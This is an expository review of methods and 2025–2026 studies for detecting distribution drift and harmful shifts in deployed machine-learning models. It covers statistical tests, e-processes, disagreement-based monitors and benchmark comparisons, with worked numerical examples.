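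The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds, for every value of a feature, the share of each sample at or below that value. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. With n new cases and m reference cases, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when

D > 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m)

Unlike the PSI threshold, the threshold for D depends on the amount of data. With a large reference sample, it is 0.19 for 50 new cases and 0.10 for 200. The test responds more to a shift in the centre of a distribution than to a change in its spread. For a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation gives a D of 0.16, about the same as moving the mean by 0.4 standard deviations.

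Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a function k that is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

If the two samples come from the same distribution, an old case and a new case are on average as similar as two old cases, so the statistic is about zero. To set a threshold, the software shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and recomputes the statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the value with the original tags exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

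A fourth approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases held back from training. A typical rule is to raise an alarm when the classifier's AUC reaches 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

### Detectors that follow errors

Let xₜ be 1 if the model gets case t wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and suppose the healthy error rate μ₀ is 10%. CUSUM, which dates from 1954, adds up the excess errors:

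Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − δ)

CUSUM raises an alarm when the running sum Sₜ exceeds a threshold λ. A small allowance δ pulls the sum back towards zero while the model is healthy. With the common settings δ = 0.005 and λ = 50, a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% adds 0.095 per case on average, so the alarm comes after about 530 cases. The Page–Hinkley test is similar but replaces the fixed baseline μ₀ with the average so far. It raises an alarm when the running sum of deviations rises more than λ above its lowest point.

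DDM, the drift detection method, tracks the overall error rate p after t cases and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2·s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3·s_min. Because p averages over all cases so far, a long healthy history delays detection. If the error rate doubles to 20% after 1,000 healthy cases, DDM takes about 240 cases to declare drift, but after 10,000 healthy cases it takes about 640. DDM can also raise a false alarm if a stream happens to start without errors. With a true error rate of 5%, 21% of streams have no errors in their first 30 cases, which can set the minimum to zero, and the next error then triggers an alarm.

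ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part of n₀ cases and a newer part of n₁. It drops the older part and signals drift when the two average error rates differ by more than

ε = √( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ½ · ln(4n/δ) )

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ, here a confidence setting, is often 0.002. With 1,000 cases in each part, ε is 0.12, so ADWIN would not yet react to a rise from 10% to 20%. Software versions use a somewhat tighter bound, but small changes still take a long time to detect.

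### How repeated testing multiplies alarms

With 14 independent features instead of the twelve in the earlier bank example, each tested daily at the 5% level, the chance of at least one alarm on a day without drift rises to

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%

In a 30-day month that makes about 15 days with a false alarm. Testing one feature for 14 days gives the same 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 14 features, a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/14 = 0.0036, which brings the chance of any false alarm back below 5% a day. The correction also makes real shifts harder to detect. If an uncorrected test based on an average would catch a shift 80% of the time, the corrected test needs about 80% more data to catch it as often. Covering a 30-day month instead of a single day would mean dividing by 420 (14 × 30), and no fixed divisor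 works for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured false alarms over time in a monitor that checks whether a language model still grades answers as human graders did. A common practice is to compare the recent average with a baseline after every new observation, using a z-test at the 5% level. On streams in which nothing changed, this procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, even though each run contained only about 240 observations. When a change was planted in the first dataset, the procedure raised the alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs, so some of its apparent successes were false alarms.

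### Tests that remain valid at every look

A different kind of test allows an operator to check the result after every case without inflating the false-alarm rate. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the model's error rate has risen above 10%. Each error doubles the gambler's money, and each correct answer multiplies it by 8/9. If the error rate is still 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

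By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching £20. A monitor that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at any point in its life. Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process.

If the error rate is 20% from the start, the gambler reaches £20 after about 67 cases. But the gambler keeps losing bets during healthy periods. If the rate rises to 20% only after 1,000 healthy cases, the gambler has almost nothing left by then and needs roughly 890 more cases to reach £20.

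Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, reduces this problem by dividing the initial £1 among many gamblers who start at different times. The one who starts at case t receives 1/(t(t + 1)) of it. In the example, the gambler who starts just after the change has only a millionth of a pound but no losses to recover, and the delay falls to about 380 cases. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that under a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the healthy period. Their method comes close to that minimum. After 4,000 to 8,000 healthy samples, it detected shifts two to five times faster than the older methods they tested, one of which had become about nine times slower.

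In the gambling picture, CUSUM tops the gambler's wealth back up to £1 whenever it falls below that, so the delay does not depend on how long the model was healthy. A false alarm is certain to come eventually, but the operator can control the average run length, which is the expected time until a false alarm. An average of at least 20,000 healthy cases requires a threshold of £20,000, which takes roughly 220 cases to reach at the higher error rate.

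How much the lifetime guarantee delays detection in practice depends on the detector it is compared with. Farran compared an e-process with seven detectors from River, a Python library for streaming data, at their default settings. Each of 10,000 synthetic streams had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. The e-process needed 77 cases on average to detect a sudden change, and ADWIN needed 27. When the change began in one small region of the inputs and then spread, the e-process needed 1,919 and ADWIN 115. ADWIN also had fewer false alarms (0.9% of streams against 3.8%), although it has no guarantee for longer streams. In Li's experiment, the e-process kept false alarms to 3% and detected a planted shift in grading after a median of 120 items on the first dataset, compared with 295 for a Page–Hinkley test calibrated on drift-free data. When a real update to the grading model caused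 a subtler change, the e-process detected it 97% of the time on that dataset, compared with 8% for Page–Hinkley.

A test with a guarantee against false alarms may still be unable to detect some kinds of change, including rising variance. Several e-processes rank each new score among the reference scores and bet on whether the ranks are drifting up or down. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that if a normal distribution becomes wider around the same centre, the average rank does not change. In their tests, an existing method of this kind had almost no ability to detect such symmetric changes. They add a second bet on how far the ranks lie from the middle. Splitting the stake equally between the two bets delays detection only slightly, by about 16 cases in the example above. An operator who wants to monitor the spread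 of a model's outputs therefore needs a test designed to detect changes in spread.

### Small batches and the stability index

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often input detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh used Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 US census records with 14 features. Each run simulated 30 days, with every day's batch drawn at random from the same distribution as the reference data. Singh repeated the run with five random seeds.

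With 50 cases a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. The KS test raised an alarm on an average of no more than 0.4 days at any batch size.

Sampling noise explains part of this. When the two distributions are nearly equal, ln(aᵢ/eᵢ) is close to (aᵢ − eᵢ)/eᵢ, which turns the index into a rescaled chi-square statistic. With no drift, its average is therefore

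E[PSI] ≈ (bins − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

For ten bins, 50 new cases and a reference sample of 30,000, this comes to 0.18. Pure noise in a small batch thus produces a larger index than the real doubling of a bin in the earlier example, and almost reaches the threshold of 0.2. The same approximation gives the number of days on which at least one of 14 independent features would pass 0.2 by chance:

| New cases per day | Average index from noise | Alarm days predicted by noise | Alarm days Singh observed |
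|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | under 0.1 | 1.6 |

The approximation accounts for the alarms at 50 cases but not for most of those at 100 or 150. Nearly empty bins may explain the rest. Many features in Adult Income are categories or have one dominant value, so software cannot divide them into ten equal bins. A bin that should hold 1% of cases is empty in 37% of batches of 100. The index uses the logarithm of each bin's share, which is infinite when the share is zero, so programs typically substitute a tiny share. If that share is 0.0001, one such bin adds about 0.05 to the index, and a few would be enough for an alarm.

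A threshold of 0.2 causes more false alarms in small batches than in large ones. Noise would rarely trigger it for a lender with thousands of applications a month, but would trigger it constantly for a hospital ward with 50 patients a week. The KS test adjusts for batch size, but with 100,000 cases in each sample it raises an alarm at a D of 0.006, and a shift that small is unlikely to affect a model's performance.

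Singh also planted real drift by raising people's ages, phasing the change in over ten days. At 200 cases a day, the share of drift days with an alarm was as follows:

| Detector | Ages raised by 5 years | Ages raised by 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 30% | 90% |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% |

Singh attributes the failure of MMD to its default similarity function. Differences in scale between features are likely part of the problem. One feature in Adult Income is a census weight that runs to hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no step that rescales the features. If that weight dominates the distance between two people, a 20-year difference in their ages would hardly change the distance.

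The paper's account of the Bonferroni correction is unreliable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the corrected and uncorrected rows in the tables are identical at every batch size for all three tests Singh applied it to. The paper also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, which is the level for seven features; the correct figure is 0.0036. Both sets of rows may show corrected results. Uncorrected KS tests on 14 independent features should produce about 15 alarm days out of 30, and ties and correlations between features are unlikely to lower that to 0.4 days. Singh also used the alibi-detect library, which applies the correction to KS tests by default. If both sets of rows are corrected, the paper compares uncorrected PSI with corrected KS tests.

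### Detectors that name the kind of drift

An alarm is more useful if it distinguishes a change in P(Y|X), which calls for retraining, from a change in P(X) alone, which may not. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell the two apart, using four kinds of generated stream, each with 20,000 cases and ten random seeds. In SEA streams, the label depends on whether a sum of numeric features passes a threshold, and the threshold changes halfway through. In STAGGER streams, a logical rule changes. In the third kind, only P(X) changes (covariate shift), and in the fourth, nothing changes.

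Oda's own detector, the two-axis monitor, compares a recent window with a reference window. Let Z record which window a case comes from. The information that a case carries about Z splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first part measures how well the inputs alone identify which window a sample came from. The second measures how much the label adds, and it is zero if P(Y|X) has not changed, however far the inputs have moved. Oda estimates both by training two classifiers to guess the window, one from inputs only and one from inputs and labels. The two parts cannot sum to more than ln 2, the information in a fair coin toss. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), explains that a very large input shift therefore forces the second part to be small, so a low value no longer shows that P(Y|X) is unchanged.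 In that case, the monitor reports the windows as incomparable.

At default settings, the detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Delay when detected (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA drifts | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| EDDM (a variant of DDM) | 100% | – | – |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 (classifier on inputs only) | 0% | all concept drifts | 1,000 |
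| WATCH (Oda's version) | 20% | 60% of SEA drifts | 34–5,506 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

(Oda's text gives DDM's false-alarm rate as 80% of stationary runs. The 65% in the table probably covers the healthy first halves of the other streams too.)

D3 missed every change in the rule, as expected from the proof in the previous section. The error-based detectors raised alarms even on streams with only covariate shift, where the rule had not changed. Adjusting their settings did not solve this. Oda tried to tune each detector to raise no false alarms on separate drift-free streams. Page–Hinkley then missed every SEA drift, while DDM and EDDM still raised false alarms at every setting Oda tried.

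The two-axis monitor had no false alarms in 40 runs and no misses in 30, but so few runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% per run and a miss rate of up to about 12%. The monitor's inventor designed the benchmark. The monitor also needs labels. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 cases, it detected concept drift exactly 1,000 cases later, although its detection of covariate shift did not change.

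Oda's results for lifetime guarantees are also mixed. An e-process version of the monitor raised no false alarms and took 20% longer than repeated testing overall, but in a separate comparison it took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear cases. On borderline drifts, repeated testing reached a verdict in 63% of runs, and those verdicts were split almost evenly between the two possible responses.

### WATCH

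WATCH (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest rival to the two-axis monitor. It scores how unusual each labelled case is, for example by the distance between the prediction and the true value, and ranks that score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler of the kind described above cannot expect to profit by betting on the ranks. WATCH extends this standard conformal test martingale by giving more weight to earlier cases whose inputs resemble the current ones, so that a mild change in the mix of inputs does not by itself make the ranks uneven. A second monitor follows the inputs alone. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to concept drift. If both do, WATCH attributes the alarms to an input shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

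Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on US medical-spending data with a planted covariate shift that was harmless, in that the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. When they planted concept drift in the same data, WATCH needed an average of 116 cases to detect it over 200 runs, while a method that tracked the intervals' failures directly needed 537. The paper's fifth version corrected its main theorem, which was false without an extra assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of past ones. That assumption holds in the setting of their experiments, so the correction does not affect these results.

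In Oda's tests, WATCH was much faster than the two-axis monitor on strong drift, detecting STAGGER changes within 34 to 51 cases. It did worse on subtle drift, missing three of five SEA changes. It also raised false alarms on two of five drift-free streams at every threshold Oda tried. This is weak evidence against WATCH, because Oda rewrote the method rather than running the original code and tested only five streams. But it does suggest that estimating the weights can introduce instability, which the theorem does not cover because it assumes the weights are correct.

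### Larger benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 test many detectors under the same conditions. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) used seven real datasets, including electricity prices, weather and gas-sensor readings. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a single change at a random point. The change was one of four kinds: removing many cases of one class, relabelling one class as another, reordering the features, or removing cases with high values of one feature. On each dataset, they repeated each kind 50 times as a sudden change and 50 times as a gradual one, so each of the 14 detectors was tested on 2,800 streams. They chose the detectors' settings for each dataset by tuning on the other six.

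Even the best detectors raised mostly false alarms. SEED, which compares older and newer stretches of errors, had one of the best overall records. When one class gradually took on another's label, it caught the change in 59% of streams, but only 23% of its alarms were correct. Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every kind, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms depends on how rare drift is, as the base-rate calculation for the bank showed. Here, each stream contained one change in up to 100,000 cases.

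An input-only detector, ABCD(X), caught 96% of sudden feature reorderings but no relabellings. It also caught none of the cases in which one class became rarer, although this usually changes the mix of inputs and so should in theory be detectable. The change was evidently too small for the detector to pick up, so an input monitor can miss drift even when the inputs contain evidence of it.

Comparing this benchmark with Farran's and Oda's shows how little a single figure says about a detector:

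| Detector | Farran: false alarms / sudden drifts caught | Oda: false alarms / drifts missed | Cerqueira and colleagues: sudden drifts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 0.9% / 99.1% | 18% / 60% of SEA drifts | 40–55% |
| DDM | 9.2% / 90.8% | 65% / 5% | 4–29% |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% / 0.4% | 13% / 5% | 0–7% |

Page–Hinkley raised a false alarm on almost all of Farran's streams and on few of Oda's, possibly because of the units. A threshold of 50 suits a count of mistakes, but Farran's model predicted a continuous quantity, and its errors can vary much more than zeros and ones. Farran also stopped each detector at its first alarm, so a false alarm ruled out a correct one later. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, the model kept learning from every new case, which can restore its accuracy before a slow detector reacts. A model with frozen parameters would keep making the errors,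 so the benchmark may overstate how often detectors would miss drift in such a model.

A detector's performance depends on the model it monitors as well as on the data. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran DDM on the same stream with different models making the predictions. DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with a naive Bayes classifier but only 1,408 with a decision tree that learns as it goes, so false alarms were about 170 times as frequent. Of three detectors, DDM had the best overall score with naive Bayes and the worst with the decision tree. In their main experiment, with ten detectors, nine configurations of another model and 16 datasets, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN caught the most drifts but was prone to false alarms, whereas Page–Hinkley and DDM raised fewer and reacted more slowly. Both this benchmark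 and the one by Cerqueira and colleagues found gradual drift, which affects models that age slowly, harder to detect than sudden drift.

### Does acting on the alarm help?

Oda compared several responses to drift alarms on the same streams. Retraining after every alarm raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on STAGGER and from 86.7% to 91.7% on SEA. Retraining only when the two-axis monitor signalled a change in P(Y|X) reached the same accuracy on both. On streams with covariate shift only, this selective policy used no labels, while retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labels and gained 0.2 percentage points. Knowing the kind of drift therefore saved labels but did not improve accuracy, because unnecessary retraining did not lower accuracy on these streams.

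Resetting a model at every alarm can make its predictions worse. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, studied models that learn continuously and start again from scratch at each alarm. They generated 500 short streams of each of four types, with one sudden change per stream. More false alarms were associated with significantly higher prediction error in 26 of 36 combinations of model, detector and stream type, and with lower error in only two. On SEA streams, where the change is mild, the models had higher error when the detector had correctly caught the drift than when it had missed it. A reset discards what the model has learned, and most of that is still useful after a mild change. Detection clearly helped only when the drift was severe.

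### What synthetic and shuffled data leave out

Most detectors' false-alarm calculations assume that healthy cases are independent draws from one distribution. Generated and shuffled streams satisfy this assumption because they lack patterns such as weekends, seasons and runs of similar customers after an advertising campaign. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that thresholds set on shuffled versions of two real data streams produced alarms in 68% to 99% of runs when the cases came in their original order, even though nobody had planted a change. These alarms came partly from genuine drift in the original data and partly from dependence between neighbouring cases. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the alarms but left the detectors with almost no ability to find corruption planted in the labels.

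Farran notes that the e-process's lifetime limit on false alarms may fail if the healthy data are not stationary. Farran's test streams were stationary until the planted change, so they did not test this case. Seasonal changes in a bank's applicants could cause false alarms even in a test with a valid proof.

Experimenters also choose how severe the planted drift is. Vaquet and Hinder used sudden synthetic changes because earlier work had found that these raise a model's error most, and milder ones would have produced too few detections to study. On real datasets, that earlier work found only marginal increases in error and could not confirm that changes in P(Y|X) do more damage than changes in P(X) alone, although they did in synthetic data. Success on planted drift therefore shows that a detector can find large changes, which may be a small part of what a deployed model encounters.

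## Experiments on monitors that look for harm rather than change

Many of the detectors in the previous section respond to any change they find, including harmless ones. Other monitors try to detect whether the model is making more mistakes, using labels when available and estimates of error otherwise. Most experiments on these monitors count an alarm as false if the model had not degraded, even if the data had changed.

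### A threshold on the rise in error

With labels, an operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare the model's error rate on labelled cases held back before deployment with its error rate since. Both rates are uncertain, so they compute an upper bound U on the original rate and a lower bound L on the deployed rate, and raise an alarm when

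L > U + ε

Here ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. The monitor updates L as labels arrive, using bounds that stay valid under repeated checking, like the e-processes described earlier. If the true increase never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure rates, for example 2.5% + 2.5%. This holds for any kind of shift, provided the cases are independent and the loss has a maximum.

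Suppose a loan model gets 100 of 1,000 held-back cases wrong. In one of the paper's simulations, a sample of that size gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, which would put U, the upper bound on the original error rate, at 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when L, the lower bound on the deployed error rate, passes 17.5%. If the deployed error rate is 25%, even a betting test with ideal stakes needs about 210 labelled cases to raise the alarm. At 18%, it needs about 43,000. At 16%, the true increase of 6 points exceeds the tolerance, but the alarm will probably never go off because the original rate might have been as high as 12.5%. A larger held-back sample would reduce the margin and let the alarm catch smaller increases.

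If the error rate changes over time, L bounds its average since deployment, so a long period of low error delays the alarm. If a model is wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 25% of later ones, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 17.5%, even before allowing for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case to reduce this delay. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a minimum average time until the first one, as with CUSUM.

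In their experiments, the rule separated harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested for a 10-point rise in error on distorted ones. Over 50 runs, the only consistently harmful distortion was moving the digits within the image, arguably the mildest distortion to a person. In a similar test on photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog consistently did significant harm.

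When true labels are scarce, operators can use the method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled cases, and the few true labels are used to correct its bias. Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 8% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 cases with true labels, the real error rate is 14% but the synthetic labels give 9%, so they underestimate it by 5 points. The corrected estimate is 8 + 5 = 13%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor, but only a good one makes it more precise. The method still requires some true labels in every round. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods without any labels depend on assumptions that are difficult to validate.

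### Predicting errors instead of observing them

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to work without labels after deployment. They train a second model, on labelled cases from before deployment, to predict the main model's error from the input alone. In their experiments on tabular data, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in error, so they use it only to flag cases where the error is probably high. They set the cut-offs on labelled data to catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of cases flagged.

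For example, suppose the estimator flags 12% of a bank's applicants before deployment. This includes 10% of all applicants for whom the loan model's error is high, and 2% who are flagged falsely because its error is low. Later, the estimator flags 20%. If false flags still account for no more than 2% of applicants, at least 18% are now flagged correctly, up from 10%. The monitor raises an alarm if the increase is larger than sampling noise and the tolerance can explain.

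This inference assumes that false flags do not become more common. The assumption would fail if the bank attracted many applicants who resembled past difficult cases but were easy to score. Amoukou and colleagues found that it held for about half of the shifts they tested, and that in the other half the excess was often below one percentage point. Like every label-free monitor, theirs misses concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

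The experiments created harmful shifts by removing most of one subgroup from the training data, such as 80% of the cases with above-median values of one feature, and bringing it back after deployment. Across 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets, the detector caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averaged the predicted errors instead of counting flags, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

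The comparison makes the flag-counting detector look better than it is, because Amoukou and colleagues judged each detector by its own definition of harm. They counted a shift as harmful if the detector's rule would have raised an alarm using the true errors. By that standard, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the flag-counting detector and 1,218 for the averaging one. When fewer shifts are harmful, a larger share of alarms will be false even if the detector is equally good. If the published percentages apply to all the shifts pooled together, the two detectors raised alarms on similar shares of the harmless shifts, about 7% and 9%.

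In a test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues counted any rise in a model's error as harmful. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The flag-counting detector caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The averaging version caught 1%. Some of the shifts that the flag-counting detector missed may have been tiny, since any rise in error counted.

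### Disagreement between plausible models

Researchers have tested disagreement between models more carefully as a sign of harm than any other label-free kind of output variance. Classifiers that fit the same training data about equally well have to give similar answers where those data are plentiful, but may differ elsewhere. Detectron trains new classifiers to match the deployed model on the training data while contradicting it as often as possible on a new batch. It raises an alarm if they contradict it unusually often. The operator has to keep the training data and train more models for each batch.

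D3M, short for disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, avoids this. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe three steps:

1. In training, the network's last layer learns to output a range of plausible class scores for each input. The deployed prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. In calibration, the software draws a batch of m held-out cases and samples 5,000 sets of plausible predictions for it. It computes each set's disagreement rate with the deployed predictions and records the highest. It does this for 1,000 batches.
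3. In deployment, the software computes the same maximum for m new cases. It raises an alarm if the result reaches a high quantile of the 1,000 records, such as the 90th percentile.

If ȳᵢ is the deployed prediction for case i and ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the prediction in sampled set k, the recorded quantity is

φ = maxₖ (share of the m cases with ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ)

D3M's signal is closely related to the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. The software samples a class for each case independently, according to the plausible probabilities. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the probability that a sampled prediction differs from the deployed one is therefore one minus the confidence. If the model is 90% confident in each of 50 cases, a set of sampled predictions differs from the deployed predictions on five cases on average, and the highest count among 5,000 sets is usually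 13 to 15. If confidence drops to 80%, the highest count is usually 20 to 22.

The example also shows that small batches produce many ties among the records, because the disagreement rate can only be a multiple of 1/m. Here the 90th percentile is 15 out of 50, and about 31% of healthy batches reach it, about three times the intended 10%. Real batches vary in confidence, which would break up some of the ties.

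### What D3M detected

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first moved a heart disease model from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The second tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 data closely. The third, Camelyon17, moved a cancer detector for tissue images to a new hospital. The table gives the share of batches in which each method raised an alarm, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases:

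| Data | D3M | Detectron | Best of the six other methods at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38 / 25 / 69% | 24 / 57 / 82% | 15 / 51 / 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 / 45 / 74% | 37 / 54 / 83% | 33 / 52 / 68% |
| Camelyon17 | 89 / 93 / 99% | 97 / 100 / 96% | 42 / 62 / 89% |

With 100 cases, D3M caught at least 91% of the batches in every dataset, and with 200 at least 99%.

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the best evidence that disagreement and uncertainty can indicate harm. The new photographs look much like the old ones, and five of the methods detected the shift in at most 12% of 50-case batches. D3M, Detectron and a method that tracks the uncertainty of an ensemble of networks detected it in 68% to 83%.

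Two choices make D3M's figures optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only training runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on unshifted data was below 10%, and kept training until they had ten such runs. An operator could apply the same check. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for how well it detected the shifts, and an operator cannot tune on shifts that have not happened yet. Even among the selected runs, results on the heart disease data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

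All three shifts were harmful, so a detector that responded to every change would have had a perfect score. To test harmless change too, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with a model that predicted death within 14 days. When they trained it on older records and applied it to successive half-years from 2018, its performance barely fell. D3M, set to a 5% level and using batches of 200, kept its false-alarm rate low compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and every method detected the shift. (The paper shows these rates as graphs, without exact figures.)

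The hospital tests do not fully separate harm from the size of the shift. The harmless change was gradual, while the harmful one was extreme (0.8% of the youngest group died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the oldest). A monitor that responded only to large shifts would do well on both tests. A stronger test would include a large shift that did no harm.

### What the guarantee covers

D3M's theoretical guarantee assumes that the correct label for each input has not changed, so it does not cover concept drift. The guarantee is also for an idealised version of D3M, which considers every classifier that makes few errors on the old data and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model.

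Under these assumptions, harm implies potential disagreement. If the deployed model has a higher error rate on the new data, then the true labelling rule is a classifier that fits the old data and disagrees with the model more often on the new data than on the old.

The paper's lemma does not establish the reverse, that a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, because no real shift can satisfy its condition. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is the model's original error rate. But disagreement can rise by at most κ, because total variation distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, and disagreement with a given classifier is an event.

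Amoukou and colleagues describe a case in which disagreement rises without harm. A model classifies everything correctly, and the data then move to a region where it is still correct. Another classifier fits the old data equally well, but its decision boundary differs in the new region, so it disagrees with the model there and a disagreement monitor raises a false alarm. D3M's guarantee against false alarms does not cover this case, because its definition of a harmless shift requires that no plausible classifier disagree with the model more than before.

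Detection can also fail when the assumptions hold. D3M compares the highest rate at which any plausible classifier contradicts the model on the old data with the highest such rate on the new data. If the rate was already as high on the old data, there is no increase to find. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then only about as high as the false-alarm rate, however large the sample. They note that a more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

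### When every sampled model makes the same mistake

Suppose 40% of a bank's applicants have large savings, and almost all such applicants in the training data repaid their loans. The model and all of its sampled variants have learned this, so they predict repayment for these applicants with 99% confidence and are right 99% of the time. For everyone else, the model is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. Then people discover that they can borrow money for a week to make their savings look larger. Applicants with large savings now make up 60% of the total, and 30% of them default.

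| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement of a sampled set | 12.4% | 8.6% |
| Error rate | 12.4% | 26.0% |

The error rate more than doubles while disagreement falls, so D3M becomes less likely to raise an alarm. This case violates the assumption that correct labels stay the same, because large savings no longer indicate what they used to.

Sampled models can also make the same mistake when the correct labels have not changed. D3M varies only the last layer of the network, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much the sampled models differ. If the earlier layers have discarded the information needed to recognise a group of cases, varying the last layer cannot recover it.

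A monitor trained on past errors can sometimes catch a shared mistake. In another of Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier performed poorly on men with blond hair. Their estimator had learned from labelled cases where the classifier's errors were high, so the monitor detected the harm when such images became more common. This works only if the weakness already appears in the labelled data. Such a monitor would miss the people with borrowed savings, because the bank's records included none.

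### How often disagreement raises false alarms

Amoukou and colleagues also ran Detectron on one of their health datasets. With batches of 2,000 or more, it caught 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Their own detector caught 40% to 74% of harmful shifts, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms on 66% of batches of 100 and 88% of batches of 1,000 that contained no shift, which a properly calibrated test should rarely do. The reference data may not have matched the supposedly unshifted batches, in which case the comparison is unfair to Detectron.

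In *When to Trust a PFN* (November 2026), Nguyen and colleagues test disagreement on a wider range of harmful and harmless shifts. The monitor, CALD, is for models that read a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. It briefly adjusts such a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on labelled reference cases. These two aims conflict less when the batch is unfamiliar, which lowers the loss on the reference cases, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low.

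Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts and was much more resistant to false alarms on harmless ones. In experiments, its signal grew with the harm a shift did rather than the size of the shift, but the researchers do not prove this link. The main comparison has the same weakness as D3M's, because the researchers chose CALD's learning rate using known shifted data. The theory covers only severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

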